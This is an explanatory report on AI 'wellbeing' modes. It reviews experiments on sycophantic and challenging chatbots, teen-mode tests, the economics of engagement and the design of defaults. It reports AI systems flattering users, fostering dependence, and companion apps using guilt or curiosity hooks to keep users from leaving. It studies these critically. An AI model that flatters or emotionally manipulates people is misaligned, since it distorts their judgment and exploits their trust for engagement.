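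These results can't be attributed to the teen mode, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, as the institute acknowledges. OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often over the period. But the fall in questions matters for any wellbeing mode, because asking before advising is the main thing that separates a collaborator from a concierge. A provider can make its assistant ask fewer questions in the same few weeks that it turns on a mode with a protective name for millions of people.

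OpenAI rejects much of the wider assessment. It says that the testers often began checking parental alerts before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute replies that some accounts that had been linked for longer still produced no alert. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says that it keeps full editorial independence, and its harsh rating doesn't suggest bias in OpenAI's favour. Common Sense Media's campaigning for stronger protection of children is a more relevant concern, because it gave the group reason to look hard for failures. The homework results are the easiest to trust, because OpenAI confirms the main one and anyone with a teen account can repeat the tests.

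It is unclear how many teenagers the automatic enrolment reaches. To test what happens when teenagers lie about their age, the testers set up several accounts with a stated age of 19 and then posed as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

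OpenAI responds that it deliberately looks for several signals and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. It says users get some added protection until then, though less than in the teen version. The test ended halfway through that period, so the accounts might still have switched later. Even so, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth year can spend at least a week outside a mode that OpenAI describes as automatic. The Next Web noted at the launch that OpenAI had not published how accurate its age prediction is, how many under-18s it identifies or how many of them later get out of the teen version.

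## Experiments with AI that disagrees, holds back or teaches

A wellbeing mode's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and what it does for each of them. Researchers have begun to test the effect on each person by randomly assigning people to AI models that flatter them, challenge them or hold back the answer. Most of these experiments also record how much people liked the AI, which affects whether they would leave such a mode on.

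### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed their behavior about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the others talked to one that disapproved of it.

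Afterward, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or take other steps to repair the relationship, a reduction of 10%.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose readers vote on who was in the wrong, and participants took the place of the person those readers had voted against. Flattery reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and about 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

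These results measure intentions, so they don't show whether any friendships were mended. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, and some participants may have been right not to apologize.

Participants preferred the model that flattered them. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the live chats, willingness to return differed by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, which implies averages of about 5.3 for the flattering model and 4.7 for the disapproving one. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so participants were, on average, still willing to return to the disapproving model. A provider that switched to such a model might lose some users to a more agreeable competitor but still have a product that most people would use again.

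Flattery affected people's judgment about as much when the reply sounded machine-like as when it sounded warm, so changing the assistant's tone would not remove this effect. People trusted the reply less when told that an AI had written it, but the reply still influenced them just as much.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral model, because people often read a neutral reply as approval. A collaborator that asks questions and lays out both sides would fall somewhere between the two.

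### Three weeks of flattery or challenge

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

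The flattering AI made people feel more understood than either alternative. They also found conversations with it more helpful and felt better afterward. But they said they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

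The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered that measure only as exploratory. People in the flattering group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did, and their emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of the other two groups. On this evidence, an assistant that stops flattering people may spare them a small harm but is unlikely to make them happier within three weeks.

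Ibrahim and colleagues also tested which style people would pick. Another 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three models, labelled only A, B and C, and then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the flattering model. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

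Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. This conclusion is fair if the aim is to protect everyone, but the result is less discouraging for an optional mode. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two models got 25% and 20% of the choices, but not which model got which share. So at least one person in five preferred the challenging AI after trying it. That is at least ten times the 1–2% coverage of opt-in features on social media.

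Much of that gap probably comes from the experiment's setup. Participants didn't have to find a setting, and they had all tried the alternatives, which few users of an ordinary assistant have done. But they chose after only three turns with each model, and some might have changed their minds after several weeks of being challenged.

### Coach, friend or ordinary chatbot

People who have only read a description of a coaching chatbot don't seem especially keen on it. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *When AI Gives Advice*) asked 148 undergraduates to rank three chatbots for advice on a personal problem. The three were an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT, a "Coach/Counselor" that gave structured guidance toward goals, and a warm, non-judgmental "Friend/Companion".

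Only a minority of students ranked the coach first, whether they trusted AI a lot or a little. Students with more trust in AI leaned toward the friend, and those with less trust leaned toward the ordinary assistant. The coach was most popular among students with middling wellbeing. The students never used any of the three, and the coach was described as providing structure, with no mention of disagreement. A coach that openly contradicts people might appeal to even fewer students.

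In another part of the paper, teachers, human resources staff and other people who give advice at work rated replies without knowing who or what had written them. They found GPT-5 slightly less eager to please than GPT-4o, but rated GPT-4o higher on every other measure and thought its advice would do more good in the long run. This supports the earlier warning that training a model to agree less isn't enough to make it a good coach.

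People also don't like every kind of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants easily distinguished chatbots designed to flatter from chatbots designed not to (d = 2.32, a very large difference). Some components of sycophancy were associated with more trust in the chatbot and a stronger intention to use it, and others with less. A provider might therefore be able to remove the kinds that put people off without losing users.

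However, people may notice flattery mainly when asked about it. In the experiments on quarrels, participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Complaints are also fairly rare. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about flattery from ChatGPT and found serious concern in about 9% of them and a loss of trust in about 1%.

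### What users upvote and what they regret

Experiments collect ratings from paid participants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at real users of Anthropic's Claude (the two lead authors worked for the company). They analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that the AI might be "disempowering" someone, which they define in three ways:

- The conversation could leave the person with false beliefs.
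- The person could let the AI make moral judgments for them.
- The person could hand over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values.

In one pattern of the third kind, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and sent the AI's messages almost word for word. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships or lifestyle.

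To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

Approval fell well below average when the conversation showed that a user had already followed the AI's script or moral verdict against their own values. These users often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

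This is relevant to Anderson and colleagues' suggestion that developers ask users some time later how things went. Delayed feedback would probably catch a message that a user regrets sending, but it would be much less effective at catching a conspiracy theory that the user still believes.

The data can't show that users prefer a disempowering reply to a better one, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated an assistant that pushed back. Users who ask for a script and get one may just be easy to please. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model that scores replies during training. They had it score several replies to each of 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering behavior. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering, so a developer who relied on such scores would probably not reduce the behavior.

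### Support people chose and support they were given

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned each participant an AI, whereas an opt-in mode reaches only people who want it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters by asking people what they wanted and then often giving them something else.

In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The final analysis covers 944 people. The AI, which was instructed to be supportive, was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

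Among people who had wanted the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. They also enjoyed the conversation more and felt more empathy from their partner. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were only about half a point more satisfied than those who got a human, and they didn't enjoy the conversation more or rate their partner's empathy higher.

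Choosing the AI changed how participants experienced it, but the AI behaved much the same whether or not they had chosen it. Another AI model graded the transcripts and found no difference in empathy between the replies to the two groups.

"Better" in the paper's title means better than a human stranger, and the ratings describe how a five-minute chat felt. Shi and colleagues did not compare two modes of an assistant or measure whether anyone's life improved. Still, their result is a reason for caution about turning on a mode for everyone because volunteers did well with it. If nobody switches the mode off, then

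average gain under a default = p × gain for choosers + (1 − p) × gain for everyone else

where p is the share of users who would have chosen the mode themselves. Suppose that 20% of users would choose a coach and gain 5 points from it, while the other 80% would gain nothing. A trial with volunteers would report a gain of 5, but a default would deliver an average of 1. If the coach annoyed the other 80% enough to cost them 1 point each, the average would fall to 0.2, and at a cost of 1.25 points the whole benefit would disappear. An easy way out would reduce that loss, provided that the annoyed users took it.

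The trials by Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues are less prone to this problem because their participants did not choose the AI's style. In that respect, the participants resemble people who open an app and find a coach already turned on. But they had agreed to talk to an AI for pay, and they did not lose an assistant they were used to.

### How assignment changes later choices

People's preferences also moved toward whatever they had been given. After the five-minute chat, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. This happened even among people who had originally wanted a human. Similarly, in the search engine experiment, a third of the people paid to use Bing chose to keep it.

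Shi and colleagues then looked for the same shift over a longer period, in a trial run with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both an AI and a human.

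| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The answers barely changed among people who had discussed only non-personal topics, so the content of the conversations mattered, not just daily contact with an AI. However, people only said what they would do, and the researchers did not track whom they actually turned to.

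A default could therefore create some of the demand that later seems to justify it, even if the provider asks users after a few weeks whether they want to keep the mode.

A coach may be less able to win people over in this way. In the 28-day trial, people whose AI more often validated their feelings or expressed affection or empathy were more likely to prefer an AI afterward. Of 13 AI behaviors, only asking about personal information did not predict this preference. These are correlations, but a coach would validate less and ask more questions, so the effects of exposure to a supportive chatbot may not apply to a coach.

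### Following advice without feeling better

A wellbeing mode can only help with decisions if people act on its suggestions, and apparently they do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), describes a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The rate was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The researchers followed up about two weeks after the conversations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

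Yet the advice brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing. Perhaps one conversation is too little to change how someone feels weeks later, or perhaps the advice was sensible but made little difference. Luettgau and colleagues tested an ordinary model, so an AI coach might do better. But a provider can't assume a mode is helping just because users follow its advice.

The 28-day ChatGPT trial is no more encouraging. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) recounts that the trial's assigned conditions had no significant effect on psychological outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

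None of these trials rules out a benefit from a well-designed coach. They suggest that researchers are more likely to detect narrower effects, such as changes in whether someone apologizes or regrets a message, than a rise in general happiness.

They would also need a comparison group that kept the ordinary assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI every day for five days. Some got a model that drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey about their lives, and others got one that had no information about them. Whichever version people used, their views of the AI's competence and usefulness and their feelings of closeness to it changed mainly through repeated use. Users who warm to a coach during the first week might therefore have warmed to any assistant.

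### Tutors that hold back the answer

Teaching modes are easier to evaluate, because a researcher can take the AI away and set an exam. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutor based on the same model, which had information from teachers about each problem and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. A third group worked without AI.

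| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

The plain chatbot helped students finish the exercises but left them worse prepared for the exam. The tutor prevented most of that harm, but its students did no better than those who had practised without AI. As in the trial of flattery, the more careful design avoided a harm but produced no clear gain.

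Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A provider that relied on students' impressions would have missed the harm from the chatbot and overestimated the benefit of the tutor.

An AI tutor can improve learning without students disliking it. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues tested a carefully designed tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in an interactive class. They learned more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated.

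However, the students were comparing the tutor with a class. Teenagers doing homework can also use a chatbot that gives them the finished answer, and neither trial measured how many would still choose the tutor. ChatGPT's study mode offers students this choice whenever it displays "Show me the answer".

### Whether people would stay

In the three-week trial of flattery, about 16% of people in the AI groups failed to complete all 12 conversations, and the rate did not differ significantly between the flattering, neutral and challenging models. People evidently put up with a challenging AI for three weeks, which is encouraging for anyone designing an AI coach. But they were paid a median of $12 an hour, plus $10 for completing every session, so they might not have come back for free.

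Other trials excluded the people who could tell us most about this. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session. The 28-day trial enrolled 2,539 people, but its analysis covers only 981, partly because the researchers dropped those who skipped too many daily tasks or sent too few messages. Someone who finds the assistant tiresome and stops opening it would be a lost user for a real product, but these studies leave that person out of the results.

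The experiments on quarrels measured loyalty by asking people, after a single exchange, how likely they were to return. None of the trials gave people an AI that challenged them and that they could turn off, then tracked for months how much they used it without being paid. It is therefore still unknown whether people would keep using an AI coach.

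## How retention and revenue shape the settings providers choose

A company would be risking its income if it turned on an AI coach for everyone without evidence that people would keep using it. How much it risks depends mainly on how it makes money.

### The provider's inequality

A company that cared only about profit would turn on a wellbeing mode by default when

G + L > (r − c) × h

Each term is an average per user per month. G is the profit from greater trust and lower churn (the rate at which customers leave), and it is negative if the mode drives people away. L is the saving in expected legal costs. h is the number of messages people no longer send, r is the revenue from one message, and c is the computing cost of answering it.

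Suppose that a mode reduces use by 20 messages a month:

| Invented figures | Free with ads | Flat subscription | Pay-per-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per message (r) | 0.5¢ | 0 | 1¢ |
| Computing cost per message (c) | 0.2¢ | 0.2¢ | 0.2¢ |
| Effect of 20 fewer messages | loses 6¢ | saves 4¢ | loses 16¢ |

When an assistant is funded by advertising, every message is another chance to show an ad. Under a flat subscription, customers pay the same however little they use the assistant, so the provider saves money when they use it less. Pay-per-use pricing gives providers the strongest reason to want more messages, but the customers who pay this way are mostly developers and businesses.

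A company that charges a flat fee still has a strong interest in keeping its subscribers. If the mode made one extra subscriber in a hundred cancel a $20 plan, the company would lose an average of 20¢ per subscriber in the first month alone, five times what it saved on computing. The financial effects also reverse if a coach makes conversations longer, as it well might. An ad-funded company would then gain from the extra messages, and a subscription company would have to pay for them.

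Timing makes the default less attractive than the inequality suggests. A company can measure a fall in use within weeks, but trust and lawsuits take years to affect its finances. Instagram's managers refused to turn on break reminders for teenagers years before Meta's legal settlement.

### Why behavior misreports what users want

Even a company that wanted only to help its users could choose badly, because it has to infer what helps them from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform with this aim. In the model, a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, and her reflective side's preferences count as what she really wants.

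After each item, there is a probability p that it appealed to her impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her reflective side decides. There is also a probability q, after each item, that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, and she leaves as soon as her reflective side gets to decide. This gives

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

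The first term counts the items she wanted and the second counts the ones she viewed on autopilot. Suppose that a wanted item is worth 1.5 to her and that viewing any item costs her 1, because she could be doing something else:

| Version of the platform | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More compulsive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
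| More compulsive still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | 9 |

An engineer who tracked only the length of visits would count the second version as an improvement, although the user's benefit has fallen by three-quarters. The third version makes each visit a net loss for the user. Her reflective side foresees this, so she stops visiting. In the last version, longer visits mean a happier user. The engineer therefore can't tell from the length of visits alone whether a change helped.

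The model fits a video feed better than a chatbot. An assistant normally waits for the user to type something, so people are less likely to keep using it without thinking, although they need only type "yes" when a reply ends by offering to do more. In the model, users also know that they overuse the product. But many people who preferred a flattering AI in the experiments on quarrels thought it was objective, so they would have no reason to quit. However, chatbot users often state their goals, and a provider can ask them later how things went. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of such extra data helps a platform interpret behavior.

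OpenAI made this kind of mistake in April 2025, when it tested several versions of GPT-4o on some of its users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

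OpenAI released HH anyway, then decided two days later to withdraw it after users complained about its flattery. The company's engineers found that they had given too much weight in training to conversations that users liked. The test had misled the company even though it measured whether people came back rather than how long they stayed.

### When companies gain from addictive features

Ichihashi and Kim (2022) make a less generous assumption about companies in *Addictive Platforms*. Their platforms are free to use and earn more the longer people stay. Each platform first chooses d, the addictiveness of its service. A higher d makes the service worse overall but makes each extra minute more tempting. The user sees each platform's d, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her time among them.

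A single platform raises d to make the user stay longer, but stops before she would refuse to join. In the example Ichihashi and Kim graph, spending time a gives the user a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d) and a loss of 0.5a. With d at zero, she would spend 0.69 units of time and have a net gain of 0.15. The platform does best with d at 0.31, when she spends 1 unit of time, 44% more, and has no net gain.

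Competition can help or hurt the user. With two platforms, she can more easily refuse a bad one, which pushes addictiveness, d, down, but each platform can also take time from the other, which pushes d up. If she has plenty of time, competition leaves her at least as well off. If she has only 0.69 units of time, a single platform already gets all of it and has no reason to be addictive. Two competitors would set d at about 0.09 and leave her with a gain of 0.11, compared with 0.15 from the single platform.

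Platforms that charge a fixed price gain nothing from extra time, so they set addictiveness (d) at zero. This doesn't always leave users better off, because they have to pay. Ichihashi and Kim show that users do better with the free, addictive services when at least two platforms compete and the total time people spend is fixed.

They also consider limits on use. A cap on everybody's time can make addictive features less profitable, but in their model nobody adopts one voluntarily, because one person's choice doesn't affect how platforms design their services. Similarly, if 2% of users turn on an opt-in wellbeing mode, the provider has little reason to change the assistant that the other 98% use.

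The free, ad-funded version of ChatGPT resembles the model's free platforms, and a paid plan resembles its fixed-price ones. But the model depends on users recognizing a bad service and refusing to join. In the experiments on quarrels, people rated flattering replies higher in quality, so a company that added flattery might attract more users.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. These apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character. The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye.

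On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to delay the user. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. This fits the idea that a company's aims affect its product, but Flourish is only one app.

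The audit doesn't show whether anyone at the other companies asked for these messages. A model trained on conversations that people continued could learn to write them without instructions.

To measure the effects, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot then gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply in this experiment was slightly different.

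| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |

Participants stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply, and anger led them to send more messages after the other manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

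The clingy and coercive replies would be risky for a company because they made people more inclined to quit and to think the company deserved to be sued. But the curiosity hook kept people six times as long as the neutral reply without significantly increasing either reaction. In the inequality, it increases use and leaves G and L roughly unchanged, so a company with advertising would profit from it. Companies have a reason to prefer subtle manipulation because people punish manipulation when they notice it.

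The participants were paid and took part in a single session, and the second experiment measured only their intentions. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test whether such messages bring people back the next day, which matters more to a subscription business than an extra minute and a half.

### What OpenAI measures and what ads bring in

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. In the same statement, it said it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

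Two months later, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is consistent with the public statement, since a company can ignore time spent and still want people to come back every day. But a coach that helped someone settle a problem in one visit would count against the goal. OpenAI also stopped automatically switching free users to slower reasoning models, reportedly after the switching had reduced daily use.

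Advertising has since given OpenAI a direct reason to want more messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads for free users and subscribers to its $8-a-month Go plan, and promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday.

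Ad revenue per user is still small. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so $2 billion a year is less than $2 per person, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. The average is higher among people who see ads, since the total count includes people who don't. If a wellbeing mode reduced use by 10% and ad revenue fell in proportion, OpenAI would lose about $200 million a year. OpenAI is large enough to afford that, but the loss would grow with its ad business.

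Some defaults would cost OpenAI almost no ad revenue. It said its initial ad test would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as mental health. Under those rules, OpenAI could turn on a teen mode, or a mode limited to conversations about mental health, without losing ad revenue. Instagram was in a different position because teenagers' time was part of its advertising business.

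### Costs that providers have accepted

Anthropic has taken a stronger public position than OpenAI. In January 2026, it published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage reliance or heavy use that isn't in a person's real interest, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is. The next month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, partly because ads would reward it for increasing the time people spend. Anthropic sells subscriptions and pay-per-use access, so by keeping Claude ad-free it gives up possible revenue but protects its existing business.

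Character.AI accepted a more obvious loss in late 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, the main thing people used the app for. Families had sued the company over the deaths of young users, so the ban probably also reduced its legal risk. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, but the ban wasn't necessarily the cause, because the lawsuits and other business problems could have contributed.

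OpenAI also gave up some popularity when it made GPT-5 less validating than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. Concern for users and concern about lawsuits both gave the two companies reason to act, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. These examples show that a provider will sometimes accept less use. They are weaker evidence that it would do so for adults whose only problem is getting too much agreement, since few of them will sue.

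### How banks got customers to waive a default

Companies are willing to use defaults and prominent buttons to promote features they want people to use. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI features that 53 existing apps and programs had pushed on their users. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the chat list, where users could not remove it. WhatsApp turned its search bar into a way to reach Meta's AI. By contrast, X users had to go through five steps to stop it from using their personal data to train AI. The researchers picked examples they had noticed, so the collection doesn't show how common the practice is. But the examples show that a company can easily get a feature in front of people, so placing a wellbeing mode four menus down is a design choice.

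A government could require providers to turn on a wellbeing mode by default. Willis (2013) argues in *When Nudges Fail* that such defaults tend to fail when companies dislike them, because the companies persuade customers to opt out. Her main example is a US rule on bank overdrafts that took effect in 2010.

Before the rule, most banks let customers overspend with a debit card and then charged them a fee. In 2006, a typical fee was $27 on a debit overdraft of about $20. If the customer repaid the overdraft within a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. About 14% of customers paid over 90% of all overdraft fees. Under the new default, banks could not charge for overdrafts from cash machines or one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to the service.

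Regulators had modelled the rule on automatic pension enrolment, but employers generally want their staff to join a pension, whereas banks wanted customers to waive the protection so that they could charge fees. By the end of 2010, 15% of all accounts at a group of large banks had waived it. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in six months, 45% had done so, and 66% at the banks with the highest rates. By 2012, some large banks were getting waivers on more than half of new accounts. Yet in a survey of people who had recently overdrawn, over 75% said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

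Some of them had agreed without understanding what they were agreeing to. In 2012, over half of those who had paid one of these fees in the past year did not believe they had signed up for the service. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) calls this "uninformed opt-out" and argues that people can become more likely to leave a default when good information is hard to get.

The default worked better than Willis suggests. At the large banks, more than half of the heaviest overdraft users were still protected by it at the end of 2010, and hardly any of them would have been before the rule. Willis also cites an estimate that overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, but that total includes fees on cheques, which the rule didn't cover. Still, the default worked worst for those who paid the most fees, the people it was meant to help.

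Chatbot providers could copy most of the banks' methods:

| What banks did | What a chatbot provider could do |
|---|---|
| Made new customers tick a box either way, so that keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it | Ask new users to pick "Coach" or "Standard", and describe Standard as faster |
| Kept asking until people agreed; almost half of those who did wanted the marketing to stop | Offer to turn the coach off in every conversation |
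| Targeted customers who overdrew often | Target heavy users, or ask just after the coach has disagreed with someone |
| Gave people who waived the protection until the end of the day to cover a shortfall | Give people who leave the mode more messages or a better model |
| Encouraged a false belief that customers had to sign up to avoid bounced cheques | Suggest that the coach makes ordinary work less accurate |

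OpenAI says free ChatGPT users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages. Nobody has shown that a provider attaches a similar trade-off to a wellbeing mode.

Willis expects a default to fail when a company strongly opposes it, the company can easily reach its customers, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. A chatbot provider can reach its users in every conversation, and few people have firm views about coaching. How strongly the provider would oppose the default depends on how it makes money. A subscription company might not mind a break reminder that reduced its computing costs, while an ad-funded one would have more reason to resist.

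To stop companies from undermining a default, a law could ban better terms for people who opt out, or require customers to try the default for a while before they can waive it. Willis doubts that such rules would be enough, and notes that the stricter ones remove much of the free choice that makes defaults attractive. Chatbot providers would also have a way around these rules that banks didn't have. A declined card payment works the same way at every bank, but a chatbot provider decides how good its coach is. It could obey the law by offering a tedious, preachy coach and letting users switch it off themselves.

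## Who should set the default: users, providers, parents or governments

Companies can undermine a default that a government imposes, as the banks did with overdrafts. But leaving the decision to companies doesn't make the default neutral, because an assistant has to start in some state, and any starting state will suit some users better than others.

*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) illustrates the problem with a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director has to put something first. She could choose the order she thinks is best for her customers, choose one at random, try to make everyone as obese as possible, or try to give people what they would have picked on their own. Opponents of paternalism favour the last option, but it may be impossible if people have no firm preference until they see the line.

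AI providers have the same difficulty. Someone who has only used an agreeable assistant may say she prefers it, and might have said the same of a coach if she had started with one. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies and found a few in which a default kept influencing people after the original conditions returned. A poll taken before a default changes may therefore understate how many people would come to support the change, and a poll taken a year afterward could have the opposite bias.

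Active choice removes the preselected option, but the provider still decides what to call the two buttons, which comes first and when to show them. Some people don't want to choose, so Sunstein and Thaler regard requiring a choice as paternalistic too.

### Tests for a good default

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) says that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". For a wellbeing mode, this presumably means the judgment of a user who understands the mode and has had time to think, which may differ from her opinion just after the coach has annoyed her. This test stops a provider from imposing its own idea of a good life. But it doesn't settle which default to choose when a user would be content with either setting once she got used to it. It is also unreliable when people misjudge what they are getting, as did many participants in the experiments on quarrels, who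 thought the flattering AI was objective.

Thaler and Sunstein also proposed the simpler rule of picking the default that the fewest people opt out of. A provider can measure this directly, but a low opt-out rate means little if opting out is hard, as with Instagram's Teen Accounts.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, work out when the default that the most people keep also maximizes welfare. Their main model fits a setting with many levels, such as a dial from 0 to 10 for how often an assistant challenges its user. People change the default only if it is far enough from their ideal level. For someone indifferent between changing it and keeping it, the loss from a poor fit equals the effort of changing the dial. That loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the person's ideal, so among everyone who keeps the default it averages about a third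 of that effort. On average, these people gain more by avoiding the effort than they lose from the poor fit, so a default that more people keep is better.

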